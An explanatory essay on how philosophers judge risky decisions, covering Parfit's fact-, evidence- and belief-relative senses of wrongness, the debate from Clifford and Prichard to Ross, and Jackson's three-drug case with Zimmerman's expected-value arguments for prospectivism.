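# Evidence-relative and fact-relative wrongness in risky decisions

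## Three ways a risky decision can be wrong

Moral philosophers disagree about what makes a risky decision wrong. Some think it depends on the facts of the situation, including facts that the person deciding could not have known. Others think it depends on the evidence she had at the time. These views usually give the same verdict, so philosophers compare them using cases in which they don't, many of them medical. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, describes a doctor whose patient will die without prompt treatment. She can give treatment A or treatment B. After carefully reviewing the evidence, she concludes that A will cure him and B will kill him. In fact, B will cure him and A will kill him. The two views disagree about which treatment she ought to give.

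B would save the man's life, which is the purpose of treating him. But if a doctor gave him B when her evidence suggested it was poison, his recovery would be luck, and few people would want her as their own doctor.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit handled such cases in *On What Matters* (2011) by distinguishing several senses of "wrong". His definitions, which an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine sets out, all build on what he calls the ordinary sense of the word:

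- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts.
- An act is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense were the things true that the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe.
- An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense were the agent's actual beliefs about the facts true.

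If the doctor gives A, she acts wrongly only in the fact-relative sense. If she gives B, she acts rightly in that sense but wrongly in the other two.

Her belief follows her evidence, so this example cannot separate belief-relative from evidence-relative wrongness. The blog post *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) summarises Parfit's six doctor cases, and in four of them the doctor's belief does not match the evidence. Together, the six cases cover every way the three verdicts can disagree.

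A person's beliefs can differ from both the evidence and the facts. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that she believes will save her patient, although it is almost certain to kill him, and he dies. She acted wrongly in the fact-relative and evidence-relative senses, and rightly only in the belief-relative sense. Another doctor prescribes what he believes is poison because he wants his patient dead, but the drug is almost certain to save the patient, and it does. He acted wrongly only in the belief-relative sense.

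An act can be wrong relative to the evidence but right relative to both the agent's beliefs and the facts. This happens when a doctor gives a drug that, on the evidence, is almost certain to kill, but believes without any grounds that it will help, and the patient recovers. In the reverse case, a would-be murderer gives a drug that, on the evidence, is almost certain to save the victim, but believes without any grounds that it will kill, and the victim dies. The murderer's act was right in the evidence-relative sense, which is a good reason not to judge acts by that sense alone.

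Finally, a decision can be judged by the facts, and the result may differ from judging it by the evidence. It differs if Kiesewetter's doctor gives A, and also in the opposite case, where a doctor gives a drug that he has every reason to think lethal and his patient lives. The same can happen with a patient's decision. Parfit (2001) remarks that if a dangerous treatment would save your life but you don't know that it would, taking it would be irrational, even though it is what you have most reason to do.

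The word "wrong" may not have three senses. The Philosophers' Magazine essay considers a simpler idea, that the word has one meaning and people apply it to different bodies of information. They can ask whether an act would be wrong given all the facts, given only the agent's evidence, or given only her beliefs. The essay objects to the phrase "given only". Suppose someone ought to do something, given only that she promised to do it. A promise she made freely binds her in a way that a promise under duress may not, so the fact that she promised doesn't settle what she ought to do, and "only" excludes the further facts that would. The essay finds neither approach satisfactory. But the objection is strongest when the information is a single isolated fact. A doctor's evidence is a fairly full picture of a patient and some drugs, and one can sensibly ask what she ought to do if that picture were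 accurate.

### Three views about what one ought to do

Three different verdicts are little help to a person who has to act. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman gives the example of a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that B would be, and her evidence, which she has not fully used, indicates C. She asks a well-informed adviser what she ought to do and hears that objectively she ought to give A, subjectively B, and prospectively C. Jill reasonably complains that this is no answer. She is conscientious, in the sense that she never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong overall, and she wants to know which drug to give. Kiesewetter makes the same point in terms of intention. A person can consistently believe that she ought to do something relative to one set of considerations and ought not to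 do it relative to another, but she cannot rationally intend both to do it and not to do it.

Parfit thought that people need all three senses of "wrong". Most others in the dispute pick one standard for what a person ought to do. Objectivists hold that it depends on the facts, known or not, so Jill ought to give A. Subjectivists hold that it depends on what she actually believes, so she ought to give B. Prospectivists hold that it depends on the evidence, so she ought to give C.

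Writers use different names for these views. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, takes the word "prospectivism" from Zimmerman. Kiesewetter calls much the same position "evidence-relative perspectivism" and lists Zimmerman among its defenders. His "perspectivism" is slightly broader because it also has a belief-relative branch, but for most purposes the two terms are interchangeable. "Subjective" causes more confusion. Kiesewetter would reserve "subjectivism" for the view that an agent's actual beliefs determine what is right, but he admits that many writers use it more broadly. For example, in the PhilPapers entry *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism*, which covers theories that judge acts by their outcomes, "subjective" consequentialism makes permissibility depend on the agent's evidence.

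### When the evidence gives only chances

Kiesewetter's doctor has evidence that points to one outcome for each treatment. Most risky decisions are messier. The evidence supports only probabilities, and a prospectivist needs some way to get from these to a verdict. The standard tool is expected value: the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates it with a rescue. If the rescuer goes west, there is a 1 in 4 chance of saving 100 lives and a 3 in 4 chance of saving 20. If the rescuer goes east, 30 people will certainly live. Counting value in lives saved:

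- West: 100 × 1/4 + 20 × 3/4 = 25 + 15 = 40
- East: 30 × 1 = 30

A consequentialist who maximizes expected value therefore goes west. But three times out of four, going west saves 20 people when the other choice would have saved 30. In those cases, going west was right relative to the evidence but, if one ought to save as many people as possible, wrong relative to the facts.

The sum also shows that the act with the highest expected value need not be the one most likely to turn out best. Zimmerman's first, deliberately rough statement of the prospective view was that one ought to do what is *probably* the best option. Under that rule, the rescuer should go east. His later formula in *Living with Uncertainty*, that one ought to do what is "prospectively best", allows a doctor to choose a safe drug she knows is not the best over two risky drugs she cannot tell apart.

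Mason says that "prospectively best" usually means highest expected value, but she allows exceptions. For instance, when a risk falls mostly on one person or group, it may be more appropriate to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A rescuer who followed that rule would also go east, where the worst result is 30 lives saved rather than 20.

### Sincerity, evidence and blame

Evidence differs from belief, even sincere belief. Kiesewetter thinks of a person's evidence as the facts she would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly, so she can have evidence and ignore it. Mason's standard is what a reasonable person would believe. She does not require perfect rationality, partly because perfectly rational people would never get into the situations real people have to deal with.

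A review of *Living with Uncertainty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the difference with the example of a book reviewer who has an unjustified professional bias against the book's author. On the subjective view, he ought to write what he thinks would be the best review he can, but the bias has already shaped what he thinks. Kiesewetter objects that using belief as the standard makes obligations too easy to escape, since a person can do so just by failing to believe an inconvenient truth despite having overwhelming evidence for it.

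Sincerity still matters when we judge what someone did. Mason imagines an officer, brainwashed by years in the army, who orders a court martial because he sincerely believes it is his duty. People might say that in one sense he did the right thing. They would be commenting on his conscience, and could consistently add that he should never have ordered the court martial.

Judgements of conscience lead to blame, which applies to agents, whereas wrongness applies to acts. In The Philosophers' Magazine essay, someone takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun, unaware that the candy is poisonous. He has saved the child's life but can still be criticised for selfishness. Parfit similarly says in *Reasons and Persons* that a doctor who does what was very likely to kill his patient deserves blame even if the patient survives. Objectivists rely on the same distinction to say that an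 agent can act wrongly without deserving blame. They can maintain that Kiesewetter's doctor ought to have given B while agreeing that nobody should blame her for giving A.

Parfit's account of blame seems to have shifted. In 1984 he called a treatment objectively right if it would in fact be best for the patient, and subjectively right if it was the most rational to prescribe given the medical evidence. "Subjective" covered both what a person believes and what he ought to believe. The later scheme separates these, and *Parfit on Moral Concepts* says that it ties blame mainly to belief. The doctors to blame in the six cases are then the three who expect to kill. Luck doesn't affect how much blame they deserve, so a failed poisoner is as guilty as a successful one. The negligent doctor who sincerely thinks that a lethal drug will help is a harder case. The 1984 account appears to condemn him,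 but the later one does not, unless he is to blame for how he formed his belief.

A wrong act can also be blameless for reasons other than ignorance. Parfit describes Clare, a consequentialist who gives her child some benefit instead of giving a stranger much greater ones. She believes she is acting wrongly, but she acts from a love for her child that it would be wrong for her to lose. Parfit calls this "blameless wrongdoing".

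### Facts and evidence on the road

The dispute between objectivists and prospectivists is about acts and involves only two of the three standards. Mason opens her paper with a driver approaching a junction she knows well in the middle of the night. Other cars are rare and she would probably see one coming, but there is a small chance she would not, and a crash at her speed would probably kill someone. Getting home sooner would let her send an email before the London stock exchange opens, which might save a lot of people a lot of money. No car is coming, though she cannot know this. She speeds through and no harm comes of it, but if even a small risk of killing someone outweighs the money, she acts wrongly on the evidence. Changing what the driver does and whether a car is coming gives the other combinations.

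| | Right on the evidence | Wrong on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the facts** | She slows down, looks both ways, sees that the road is clear and crosses. | She speeds through in the dark, and no car is coming. |
| **Wrong on the facts** | She slows down, looks both ways and pulls out in front of a car without lights. | She speeds through in the dark and hits a car. |

The careful driver who causes a crash is the hard case for ideas about responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* entry describes an account on which a driver who acts permissibly given her evidence is not culpable, and so not liable to defensive force, even though she endangers someone. Many philosophers find it implausible that her potential victim is not permitted to fight back. A careful decision about national policy can also cause harm. Guerrero imagines a president who consults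 a range of experts, deliberates at length and signs a law, believing that this is morally right. For complicated reasons that none of the experts could have anticipated, the law does more harm than a veto would have done.

Someone who develops advanced AI in the sincere belief that its benefits outweigh its risks may be in that president's position or closer to the biased reviewer's. Sincerity shows only that the decision is not wrong in the belief-relative sense. Whether it is wrong in the evidence-relative sense depends on what the available evidence supports, which a developer with a career or a fortune at stake may judge poorly. Whether it is wrong in the fact-relative sense depends on what the technology eventually does, which nobody can check in advance. A good outcome would not show that the gamble was reasonable, and a developer whose work ends in disaster could have meant well and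 still have ignored the evidence.

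## Early answers: sincere belief, actual results and ignorance of fact, 1877–1947

In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants aboard. The ship has often needed repairs, and he suspects he ought to pay for an overhaul. But it has come home safely from many voyages, and he talks himself out of his doubts by dwelling on that. He watches it leave without worry. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

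Clifford holds that the shipowner is guilty of the passengers' deaths, even though he sincerely believed that the ship was sound. His sincerity does not excuse him because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2017). He had formed his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. By the time the ship sailed, he may have been unable to think otherwise, but he had knowingly worked himself into that state.

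Clifford also holds that the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, only "not found out". He says the same about people who accuse their neighbours of serious wrongdoing without investigating. Even if the neighbours later turn out to be guilty, the accusers had no right to believe it when they did.

These judgements concern how someone came to hold a belief. Clifford saw that a critic might want to judge the action instead, since the shipowner could have been certain that his ship was sound and still have thought it his duty to have her examined before trusting so many lives to her. Clifford granted this, but he thought belief and action were hard to separate, because a man who has already made up his mind cannot carry out a fair inspection. In Parfit's terms, sending the ship was right in the belief-relative sense but wrong in the evidence-relative sense, and it was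 wrong in that sense whether or not she sank.

### Results and blame

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore disagreed about the importance of results, arguing in *Ethics* (1912) that an act is right if nothing else the agent could have done would have had better consequences. He meant the consequences that actually follow, foreseeable or not. By "better" he meant containing more of what is good in itself. Zimmerman notes that for Moore this included love, knowledge and virtues such as compassion, as well as pleasure.

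An obvious objection to judging acts by their actual results is that a reckless person may be lucky and cause no harm. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, sets out Moore's reply using the example of a driver who fails to slow down at a crossroads. The driver may well be to blame, but it doesn't follow that he has done wrong, because whether he has done wrong depends on what actually happened.

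Moore could therefore accept most of what Clifford says about the shipowner. If the ship arrives, Moore can agree that the owner deserves blame and deny only that sending it was wrong. This position is strong because nearly everyone agrees that whether an act is wrong and whether the person deserves blame are separate questions. But it has the odd result that someone can deserve severe blame for doing the right thing.

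W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who was not a consequentialist, reached a similarly odd conclusion in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose he has promised to return a book to a friend. Ross thought his duty was to get the book to the friend, so he has done his duty if he packs it carelessly and it arrives, but not if he packs it with great care and it gets lost. He wrote that success is "the only test, and a sufficient test". He called this consequence "curious" but accepted it by separating the rightness of an act from its moral goodness. The careless sender did the right act badly, and the careful one failed in his duty but behaved well. Zimmerman fairly complains that in 1930 Ross assumed this view of promises more than he argued for it.

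### Prichard on ignorance of fact

Ross gave up the view within nine years and credited the change to his colleague H. A. Prichard. Prichard led a group of moral philosophers in Oxford between the wars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*, the group included Ross, and its members are now known, together with C. D. Broad and A. C. Ewing at Cambridge, as the British Intuitionists. In his 1932 lecture "Duty and Ignorance of Fact", Prichard asked whether a person's duty depends on his situation or on his thoughts about it. He warned his audience that the question had little bearing on practical life.

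He began by arguing that a moral rule such as "support your parents if they are poor" requires people to change something in the world, which they can do only indirectly. Strictly speaking, someone who writes to a friend with news of the family just puts ink on paper, and whether the friend gets the news depends on what happens to the letter. So if duties depend on the facts, a rule applies to a person only when something needs changing and something he can do directly would change it.

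Prichard illustrated this with a bystander who wonders whether he ought to shout to revive a man who appears to have fainted. The answer seems to depend on whether the man has fainted and whether a shout would revive him, and if the bystander wants to settle his doubt about what to do, he will try to find out. Prichard admitted that objectivism is attractive here, because people don't like to think that their duties depend on their own state of mind, and they like to think that when they have done their duty they have actually helped someone.

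But the bystander may be unable to tell whether the first condition holds, and Prichard thought that nobody ever knows that the second one does. Someone can give a sick man medicine, watch him recover, and still not know that the medicine cured him. If duties depend on the facts, then, nobody can know that he has any particular duty, or even that anyone has ever had one. The bystander can know only that he ought to shout if the man has fainted and a shout would revive him.

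Prichard found other consequences of objectivism just as hard to accept. Some people once sincerely believed that it was a duty to torture heretics. Most people now think that it was wrong, and Prichard traced the disagreement to different opinions about the effects of torture. An objectivist would have to say that nobody knows or ever will know which side is right, and that the torturers may have been right. A person could also do his duty out of spite. If he shouts to annoy a man he thinks is asleep, but the man has fainted and the shout revives him, then shouting was his duty, although he thought he ought not to do it.

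Prichard's argument from knowledge is weaker than he supposed, because he equated knowledge with certainty. By ordinary standards a doctor can know that a well-tested medicine works, and an objectivist who accepts those standards can say that people know many of their duties. Ross later pointed out that even on Prichard's strict standard, people could know conditional moral rules, much as a geometer can prove things about triangles without knowing that the figure on the page is a triangle.

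Prichard's motorist is a better case because it doesn't depend on how much we assume people know. A driver is about to turn from a side road into a main road and cannot tell whether there is any traffic. If objectivism is true, he has a duty to slow down only if something is in fact coming. If he slows down and finds the road empty, he ought to conclude that he was wrong to think he had to. Prichard thought this plainly false. Slowing down is like taking out insurance for other people's benefit, and nobody thinks it was a mistake to insure a house because it didn't burn down.

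Moore would say that the driver who doesn't slow down is to blame even if the road is empty. He then has to explain what the driver is to blame for, since on his view speeding through was right. He could say that people deserve blame for risking a wrong, whether or not they commit it. That seems true, but it comes very close to admitting that they ought not to take the risk.

### From the facts to the agent's thoughts

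Prichard concluded that duties depend on what the agent thinks. The bystander ought to shout if he thinks it likely enough that the man has fainted and that shouting would revive him. He can usually tell by reflecting whether he thinks so, and therefore whether he has a duty to shout. Prichard conceded that in borderline cases the bystander could not tell whether he thought it likely *enough*.

Prichard moved from basing duty on the facts to basing it on the person's thoughts, rather than on the evidence, because of his view of probability. He thought that there were no probabilities in nature. A man on the ground either has fainted or hasn't, so "He has probably fainted" had to describe the speaker's state of mind. Zimmerman calls this confused. How likely something is, in the sense that matters here, depends on the evidence available to the person, whatever he makes of it. Suppose that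 Prichard's driver is daydreaming and never thinks about traffic. His evidence gives him good reason to slow down, but if his duty depends on his thoughts, he has no duty to do so. The case therefore counts against objectivism but doesn't show that subjectivism is true.

Prichard faced two more difficulties. One was that people argue about duties by arguing about facts. If A thinks he ought to vote for X, B may try to change A's mind by telling him what X will do in office, which suggests that A's duty depends on what X will do. Prichard replied that B is trying to give A a new duty by giving him a new opinion, and that once the argument is over, everyone will judge A's duty by what A then believes.

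The other obstacle worried Prichard more. An act seems to be a duty because of what the act is like, so it is hard to see how someone's merely *thinking* that it would help could make it a duty. Prichard argued, first, that nobody can have a duty to succeed. A person who tries to move his hand may have become paralysed without knowing it, yet he makes the same effort as if the hand had moved. The most he can have a duty to do is to "set himself" to bring something about. Second, Prichard argued that "ought" describes a person, whereas "right" seems to describe an act. If having a duty is a fact about the bystander, it is less mysterious that it depends on what he thinks, which is another fact about him.

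Zimmerman rejects the first part, which Ross adopted. Ross's version relies on the idea that people have duties only to do what they completely control, but nobody completely controls anything. Even making an effort depends on having been born and on not fainting first. If there are any duties at all, partial control must be enough, so returning a book can be a duty, as can trying to return it.

### Why Ross changed his mind

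Ross announced in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939) that Prichard had persuaded him. In the chapter *The General Nature of What Is Right*, he calls Prichard's reasoning "so conclusive" that he can do no better than reproduce it. But he adds his own arguments, and his final view goes further than Prichard's.

Ross asks what it would be reasonable for a man to do if he wanted to do his duty. A carelessly packed book may reach its owner because someone at the Post Office is unusually vigilant, but nobody would say that it was reasonable to pack it carelessly, since the sender couldn't have foreseen this. Ross thinks it also isn't reasonable for the sender to do what a better-informed person would expect to work, if he himself has no idea that it would. He concludes that it is reasonable for the sender to do what he thinks is likely to work. Zimmerman replies that this argument rules out the facts,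 and perhaps other people's information, as the standard of what is reasonable, but not the sender's own evidence. For example, a man who misreads a clear label may think that his parcel will arrive when his evidence shows that it won't.

Ross then distinguishes between two kinds of mistake that the agent's thoughts may contain. Consider an inquisitor who believes that torture will save a heretic's soul, and also believes that saving a soul justifies torture. Suppose that both beliefs are false. Ross lists three acts that might have a claim to be the inquisitor's duty:

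- the act that suits the actual circumstances, which is to leave the heretic alone
- the act that would really be right if the circumstances were as he supposes, which is still to leave him alone, since even a saved soul would not justify torture
- the act that he himself thinks right in the circumstances as he takes them to be, which is torture

Ross does not use the example of the inquisitor, but he clearly holds that a man's duty is the last of these. His main reason is that a person must be able to do his duty in the belief that it is his duty. Someone who is wrong about the facts or about morality cannot do what is really best while believing it to be right, but he can always act on his own convictions. Ross also appeals to blame. He thinks that failing in a duty normally deserves blame, and that a man who does what he mistakenly thinks is his duty is less blameworthy than one who does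 what really is best while thinking it wrong.

The comparison is persuasive about blame but shows much less about duty, unless one assumes that people are to blame whenever they fail in a duty. That assumption leaves no room for excuses, which Ross had allowed for in 1930 when he said that a careful sender might fail in his duty and still behave well. Zimmerman quotes another philosopher's description of Ross's conversion as "one of the stranger episodes in the history of ethics", but it is less strange given that Ross, like Prichard, thought he had only two options. Once he had concluded from the motorist example that duty didn't depend on the facts, he took the other option.

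### The case against subjectivism, and the replies

Zimmerman collects several objections to the view that Ross ended up with. They apply to an agent who knows that subjectivism is true.

If duty depends on belief, an agent could find out his duties by introspection and could be wrong about them only if he made a mistake in reasoning. This makes conscientious inquiry seem pointless, because a doctor who wonders whether she is treating a patient correctly would only need to check which treatment she believes is best.

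Ross has a partial answer. People often have some time between asking what they ought to do and having to act, and he says that they should aim at the act that would really bring about the right result. Since they can't know which act that is, they should settle for what seems best after the fullest consideration they have time for. They should act only when time is running out or when more thought would not improve their judgement. So if the doctor has an afternoon to look things up, she shouldn't just rely on her current opinion. But if every duty depends on what the agent thinks, so does the duty to look things up, and a complacent doctor who sees no need to check doesn't have that duty.

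This gives the subjectivist a surprisingly good account of Clifford's shipowner. Before he convinced himself that the ship was safe, he suspected that it needed an overhaul and that he ought to pay for one. A subjectivist can condemn him for failing to do what he then thought he ought to do, while still saying that he did his duty on the day of sailing. But this account doesn't cover a shipowner who has never thought about the condition of his ships. Clifford's principle condemns him too, provided that he had no good grounds for thinking the ship safe.

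The thoughtless shipowner also raises the problem of missing beliefs. On the subjective view, someone who has no belief about which act is best has no duty at all. A subjectivist might reply that people believe many things they are not currently thinking about, so even the daydreaming driver believes that junctions are dangerous. That helps with absent-minded people, but not with someone who has never cared enough to form an opinion.

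Zimmerman adds that subjectivism conflicts with a principle Ross himself relied on, that people can only have a duty to do what they can do. A man may believe he ought to make some effort without knowing that he is about to faint and will be unable to. Subjectivism implies that his belief gives him a duty he can't carry out.

The most serious objection to subjectivism is that it implies sincere fanatics ought to act on their convictions, however vile. If an inquisitor believes that torturing a heretic is the best thing he can do, then he ought to do it. Prichard had objected to objectivism because it implied that the torturers of heretics *may* have been right, but subjectivism implies that the sincere ones were right.

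Ross called the "double dose of subjectivity" the strongest apparent objection to his view. He replied that the inquisitor's belief doesn't make torture right in every sense. Some act would in fact be best, and the inquisitor is mistaken about which one. His conscience needs improving, and he should be ashamed of an act that is right only because it fits his false convictions. He may also be to blame for earlier acts that blunted his moral sense. Ross insisted that conscientious people have often done deplorable things.

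Mason rejects subjectivism but explains its appeal through two connected thoughts. It seems pointless to tell someone to do what a reasonable person would do if he is not reasonable enough to work out what that is, and unfair to hold him responsible for not following an instruction he couldn't follow. For example, an inquisitor who is told that he ought to spare the heretic will not recognise this as his duty.

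This is a reason to be careful about blaming him, and perhaps a reason to argue with him, but it is hard to see why it should give him a duty to torture anyone. If he asks for advice, a sensible adviser will tell him to stop, however sincere he is. Ross can explain this by saying that the adviser is trying to change the man's convictions, as B tries to change A's vote. But surely the adviser also thinks it is already true that he should stop.

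### Ewing's three senses

Ewing offered a different solution in *The Definition of Good* (1947), distinguishing three senses of "ought". In one sense, a person ought to do what would in fact be best; in another, what is best to choose on the evidence available; and in a third, what he himself thinks he ought to do. Ross had also separated several senses of "right", but he had not distinguished evidence from opinion. Ewing gave evidence its own sense, which is the one needed for the cases of the daydreaming driver and the thoughtless shipowner.

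Zimmerman lists Ewing among the philosophers who accept several senses of "ought". He objects to all of them, as the doctor Jill in his example objects to her adviser, that someone who asks what he ought to do is asking one question. Clifford's shipowner faces the difficulty on the day of sailing. While he still had doubts, his evidence and his own opinion both supported an overhaul. Now that he has argued himself out of his doubts, he ought in one sense to keep the ship in port and in another to let her sail, and he can't do both.

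## The three-drug case and the argument for prospectivism, 1980–2008

Prichard's driver slows down at the junction without knowing whether a car is coming. If one is, slowing down is the best thing he can do, so he can hope that he is doing what an objectivist thinks he ought to do. The American philosopher Donald Regan, in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), introduced a kind of case in which a cautious person can't hope for this. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson redescribed it in 1991. Most later writers follow Jackson's version, although a version about trapped miners is almost as famous.

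Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, quotes Jackson's case in full. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a skin complaint that is "minor but not trivial". She has read the literature carefully and has three drugs to choose from. One will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of the other two, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Jackson calls the safe drug A, while Zimmerman uses A for one of the risky drugs, so this description omits the letters.

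Jill should obviously give the safe drug. But she knows that it isn't the best drug for John, because one of the risky drugs would cure him completely. Someone who knew which drug that was would act wrongly by giving him the safe one. So giving the safe drug is wrong in the fact-relative sense, and Jill knows this before she prescribes it.

Littlejohn, in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*, shows what is new about Jill's case by comparing it with a simpler one. Suppose a doctor's evidence indicates that one drug will cure her patient completely, a second will cure him partly and a third will kill him. She gives him the first, but the evidence was misleading and he dies. An objectivist can say that she made an excusable mistake, since she was trying to do what was best and had good reason to think she was doing it. Nobody can say this about Jill if she gives the safe drug, because she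 isn't trying to do what is best.

The case is a problem for objectivists who allow for uncertainty by saying that people should do whatever is most likely to be best. Each risky drug has a 50% chance of being best and the safe drug has none, so on this rule Jill should pick one of the risky drugs at random. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, uses the case to reject a similar rule, that people who don't know what would be best should do what seems best on their evidence. Jill's evidence guarantees that the safe drug is only second best.

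### How much risk is too much?

Expected value gives the right answer because it accounts for how bad the worst outcome is. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, gives Zimmerman's figures. A full cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40 and death −100. Zimmerman assigns 0 to leaving John untreated, which would make his complaint permanent. He also stipulates that the partial cure is certain.

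| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Either risky drug | 50 × 1/2 − 100 × 1/2 | −25 |
| Safe drug | 40 × 1 | 40 |
| No treatment | 0 × 1 | 0 |

The safe drug wins easily, and even doing nothing is better than gambling. But a risky drug would be the better choice if it were unlikely enough to kill. To find out how unlikely, let *p* be the probability that it kills, *G* the value of a full cure, *L* the size of the loss if the patient dies (here 100) and *S* the value of the safe drug. The risky drug has the higher expected value if

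(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* > *S*

Rearranging this gives

*p* < (*G* − *S*) / (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Its numerator is what Jill gains by gambling successfully instead of playing safe, and its denominator is the difference between winning and losing the gamble. With Zimmerman's figures, it is (50 − 40) / (50 + 100) = 10/150, or 1 in 15.

Suppose that a new trial leaves Jill 90% sure, on good evidence, that one of the risky drugs is the cure. That drug is now by far the most likely to be best. Its expected value is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, which is less than the safe drug's 40, so she should still give the safe drug. She would have to be more than 93% sure for the gamble to be worthwhile.

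Zimmerman's figures imply that a 1 in 20 chance of killing John would be worth taking to cure his skin complaint completely instead of partly, which no sensible doctor would accept. If death counts as −10,000, each risky drug has an expected value of −4,975, and the break-even probability of death falls to 10/10,050, or about 1 in 1,000. When the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, multiplying the loss by ten divides the acceptable risk by roughly ten.

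The original verdict hardly depends on the figures. At even odds, the safe drug is better than the gamble as long as it is worth more than −25, so even a sugar pill would be a better choice for Jill to give John than a risky drug. As Smith notes, Zimmerman himself points out that the verdict holds for a wide range of values, including vague ones. The figures matter much more when the odds are uneven. In Feldman's similar story, a full cure is worth 100, death −100 and the safe drug 75, so the options break even when the risky drug has a 1 in 8 chance of causing death.

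### Zimmerman's argument against objectivism

In an earlier book, Zimmerman had leaned towards Moore's side. According to Littlejohn, Regan's examples changed his mind. Zimmerman's argument in *Living with Uncertainty* relies on the conscientious agent:

1. A conscientious agent never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong overall.
2. If Jill is conscientious, she will give the safe drug.
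3. If objectivism is true, giving the safe drug is wrong, and Jill is in a position to know that it is.
4. So objectivism is false.

The first premise allows for ignorance. Zimmerman adds that a conscientious person need not always do what she believes to be right, because she may have to act without any belief about what is right. This is why the argument needs a third drug. In a later book, Zimmerman considers a doctor who can either prescribe penicillin or do nothing, and who doesn't know whether penicillin would cure her patient or poison him. If it would cure him, objectivism implies that she ought to prescribe it. But a doctor who accepts objectivism and withholds the penicillin doesn't believe that she is acting wrongly, because she doesn't know what it would do. If Jill accepts objectivism and prescribes the safe drug, she does believe that she is acting wrongly, because she knows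 that one of the risky drugs would be better.

The premises show only that Jill can't be conscientious, give the safe drug and believe objectivism all at once. Objectivism might still be true, even if she doesn't believe it. The argument against it also relies on the fact that objectivists would give the safe drug too. Zimmerman thinks, in Littlejohn's words, that everyone would, "including the ghost of G.E. Moore". If objectivists do this with a clear conscience and say they ought to do it, they don't seem to believe their own theory.

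An objectivist might reply that Jill is only reducing a risk, but it can't be the risk of acting wrongly. If objectivism is true, giving the safe drug is certainly wrong, whereas giving either risky drug has an even chance of being right. A doctor who cared only about avoiding objective wrongdoing would pick one of the risky drugs at random. Jill must be trying to reduce the risk of harm to John, and the objectivist has to explain why a conscientious person would put that ahead of doing her duty.

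Littlejohn suggests on the objectivist's behalf that Jill's obligation is conditional. He imagines advising a student who would do best to study law but is determined to do graduate work in philosophy. Since she won't go to law school, a conscientious adviser can tell her to choose a highly ranked philosophy programme. Perhaps Jill likewise ought to give the safe drug *given that* she doesn't know which of the others is the cure, although without qualification she ought to give the cure. But the student is choosing to do less than the best, whereas Jill would willingly give John the cure if she could identify it. Zimmerman doesn't think conditional obligations help the objectivist, and Littlejohn admits it is hard to see what a principled version of this reply would look like.

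Most critics since 2008, including Graham and Smith, have gone after the first premise instead.

Although the case is about a patient's welfare, Zimmerman doesn't direct his argument only at consequentialists. He uses "best" broadly enough to cover any moral theory that ranks a person's options, for example by their results, the compassion they show, or how well they respect people's rights. Any such theory can hold either that people ought to do what is actually best by its standard or that they ought to do what is best on the evidence. Spelman similarly observes that Jackson meant to refute only an objective form of consequentialism, but that the case threatens any objectivist theory on which consequences sometimes matter.

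Prospectivism also gives a new answer to Ross's question about the borrowed book. Zimmerman says that the borrower's obligation is to do what is most likely to get the book back to its owner on time. The borrower does his duty if he packs the book carefully, even if the post loses it, and fails to do it if he packs the book carelessly, even if it arrives. In 1930 Ross thought the opposite in both cases. Zimmerman's answer is consistent with what Jill's case shows about likelihood, because the promise has only one result at stake and the most likely way to achieve it therefore also has the highest expected value.

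### Evidence, values and best bets

The probabilities in Zimmerman's version of prospectivism are the degrees of confidence that a person's evidence warrants, whatever her actual confidence. Suppose Jill has a hunch about one of the risky drugs and feels 99% sure that it is the cure, although her evidence warrants only 50% confidence. If the probabilities were based on her own confidence, the drug would have an expected value of 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 100 = 48.5, and she ought to give it. On her evidence, its expected value is −25, so she ought to ignore her hunch.

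This makes it important to know what evidence a person has, and Zimmerman doesn't say much about that. He counts as her evidence whatever is immediately available to her, whether or not she uses it, but he admits that he can't explain exactly what makes evidence available. Littlejohn worries that this makes Zimmerman's view hard to test, since critics can't work out what it implies about a case unless they know what evidence the agent has. The vagueness doesn't matter in the three-drug case, because Jackson tells us what Jill has learned from the literature.

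Zimmerman's second refinement makes the values of outcomes relative to the doctor's evidence as well. She may know exactly what each treatment would do and still not know how much some of its effects matter morally. If what she ought to do depended on the true values, whether or not she knew them, a new three-drug case could arise in which she knew all the ordinary facts but couldn't tell which of two full cures had a morally terrible side effect. Zimmerman calls the resulting measure "expectable value" to distinguish it from expected value, which uses the actual values of the outcomes.

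Suppose a drug would certainly cure John completely, but Jill has to test it on fish first. She knows how much the test would hurt them but not how much their pain matters. On her evidence, there is a 9 in 10 chance that it counts for nothing and a 1 in 10 chance that it counts for −200, so its expectable value is −200 × 1/10 = −20. A complete cure is worth 50, so the expectable value of using this drug is 50 − 20 = 30. The safe drug, which needs no test, is worth 40. Jill ought to give the safe drug, even though the other one is probably better.

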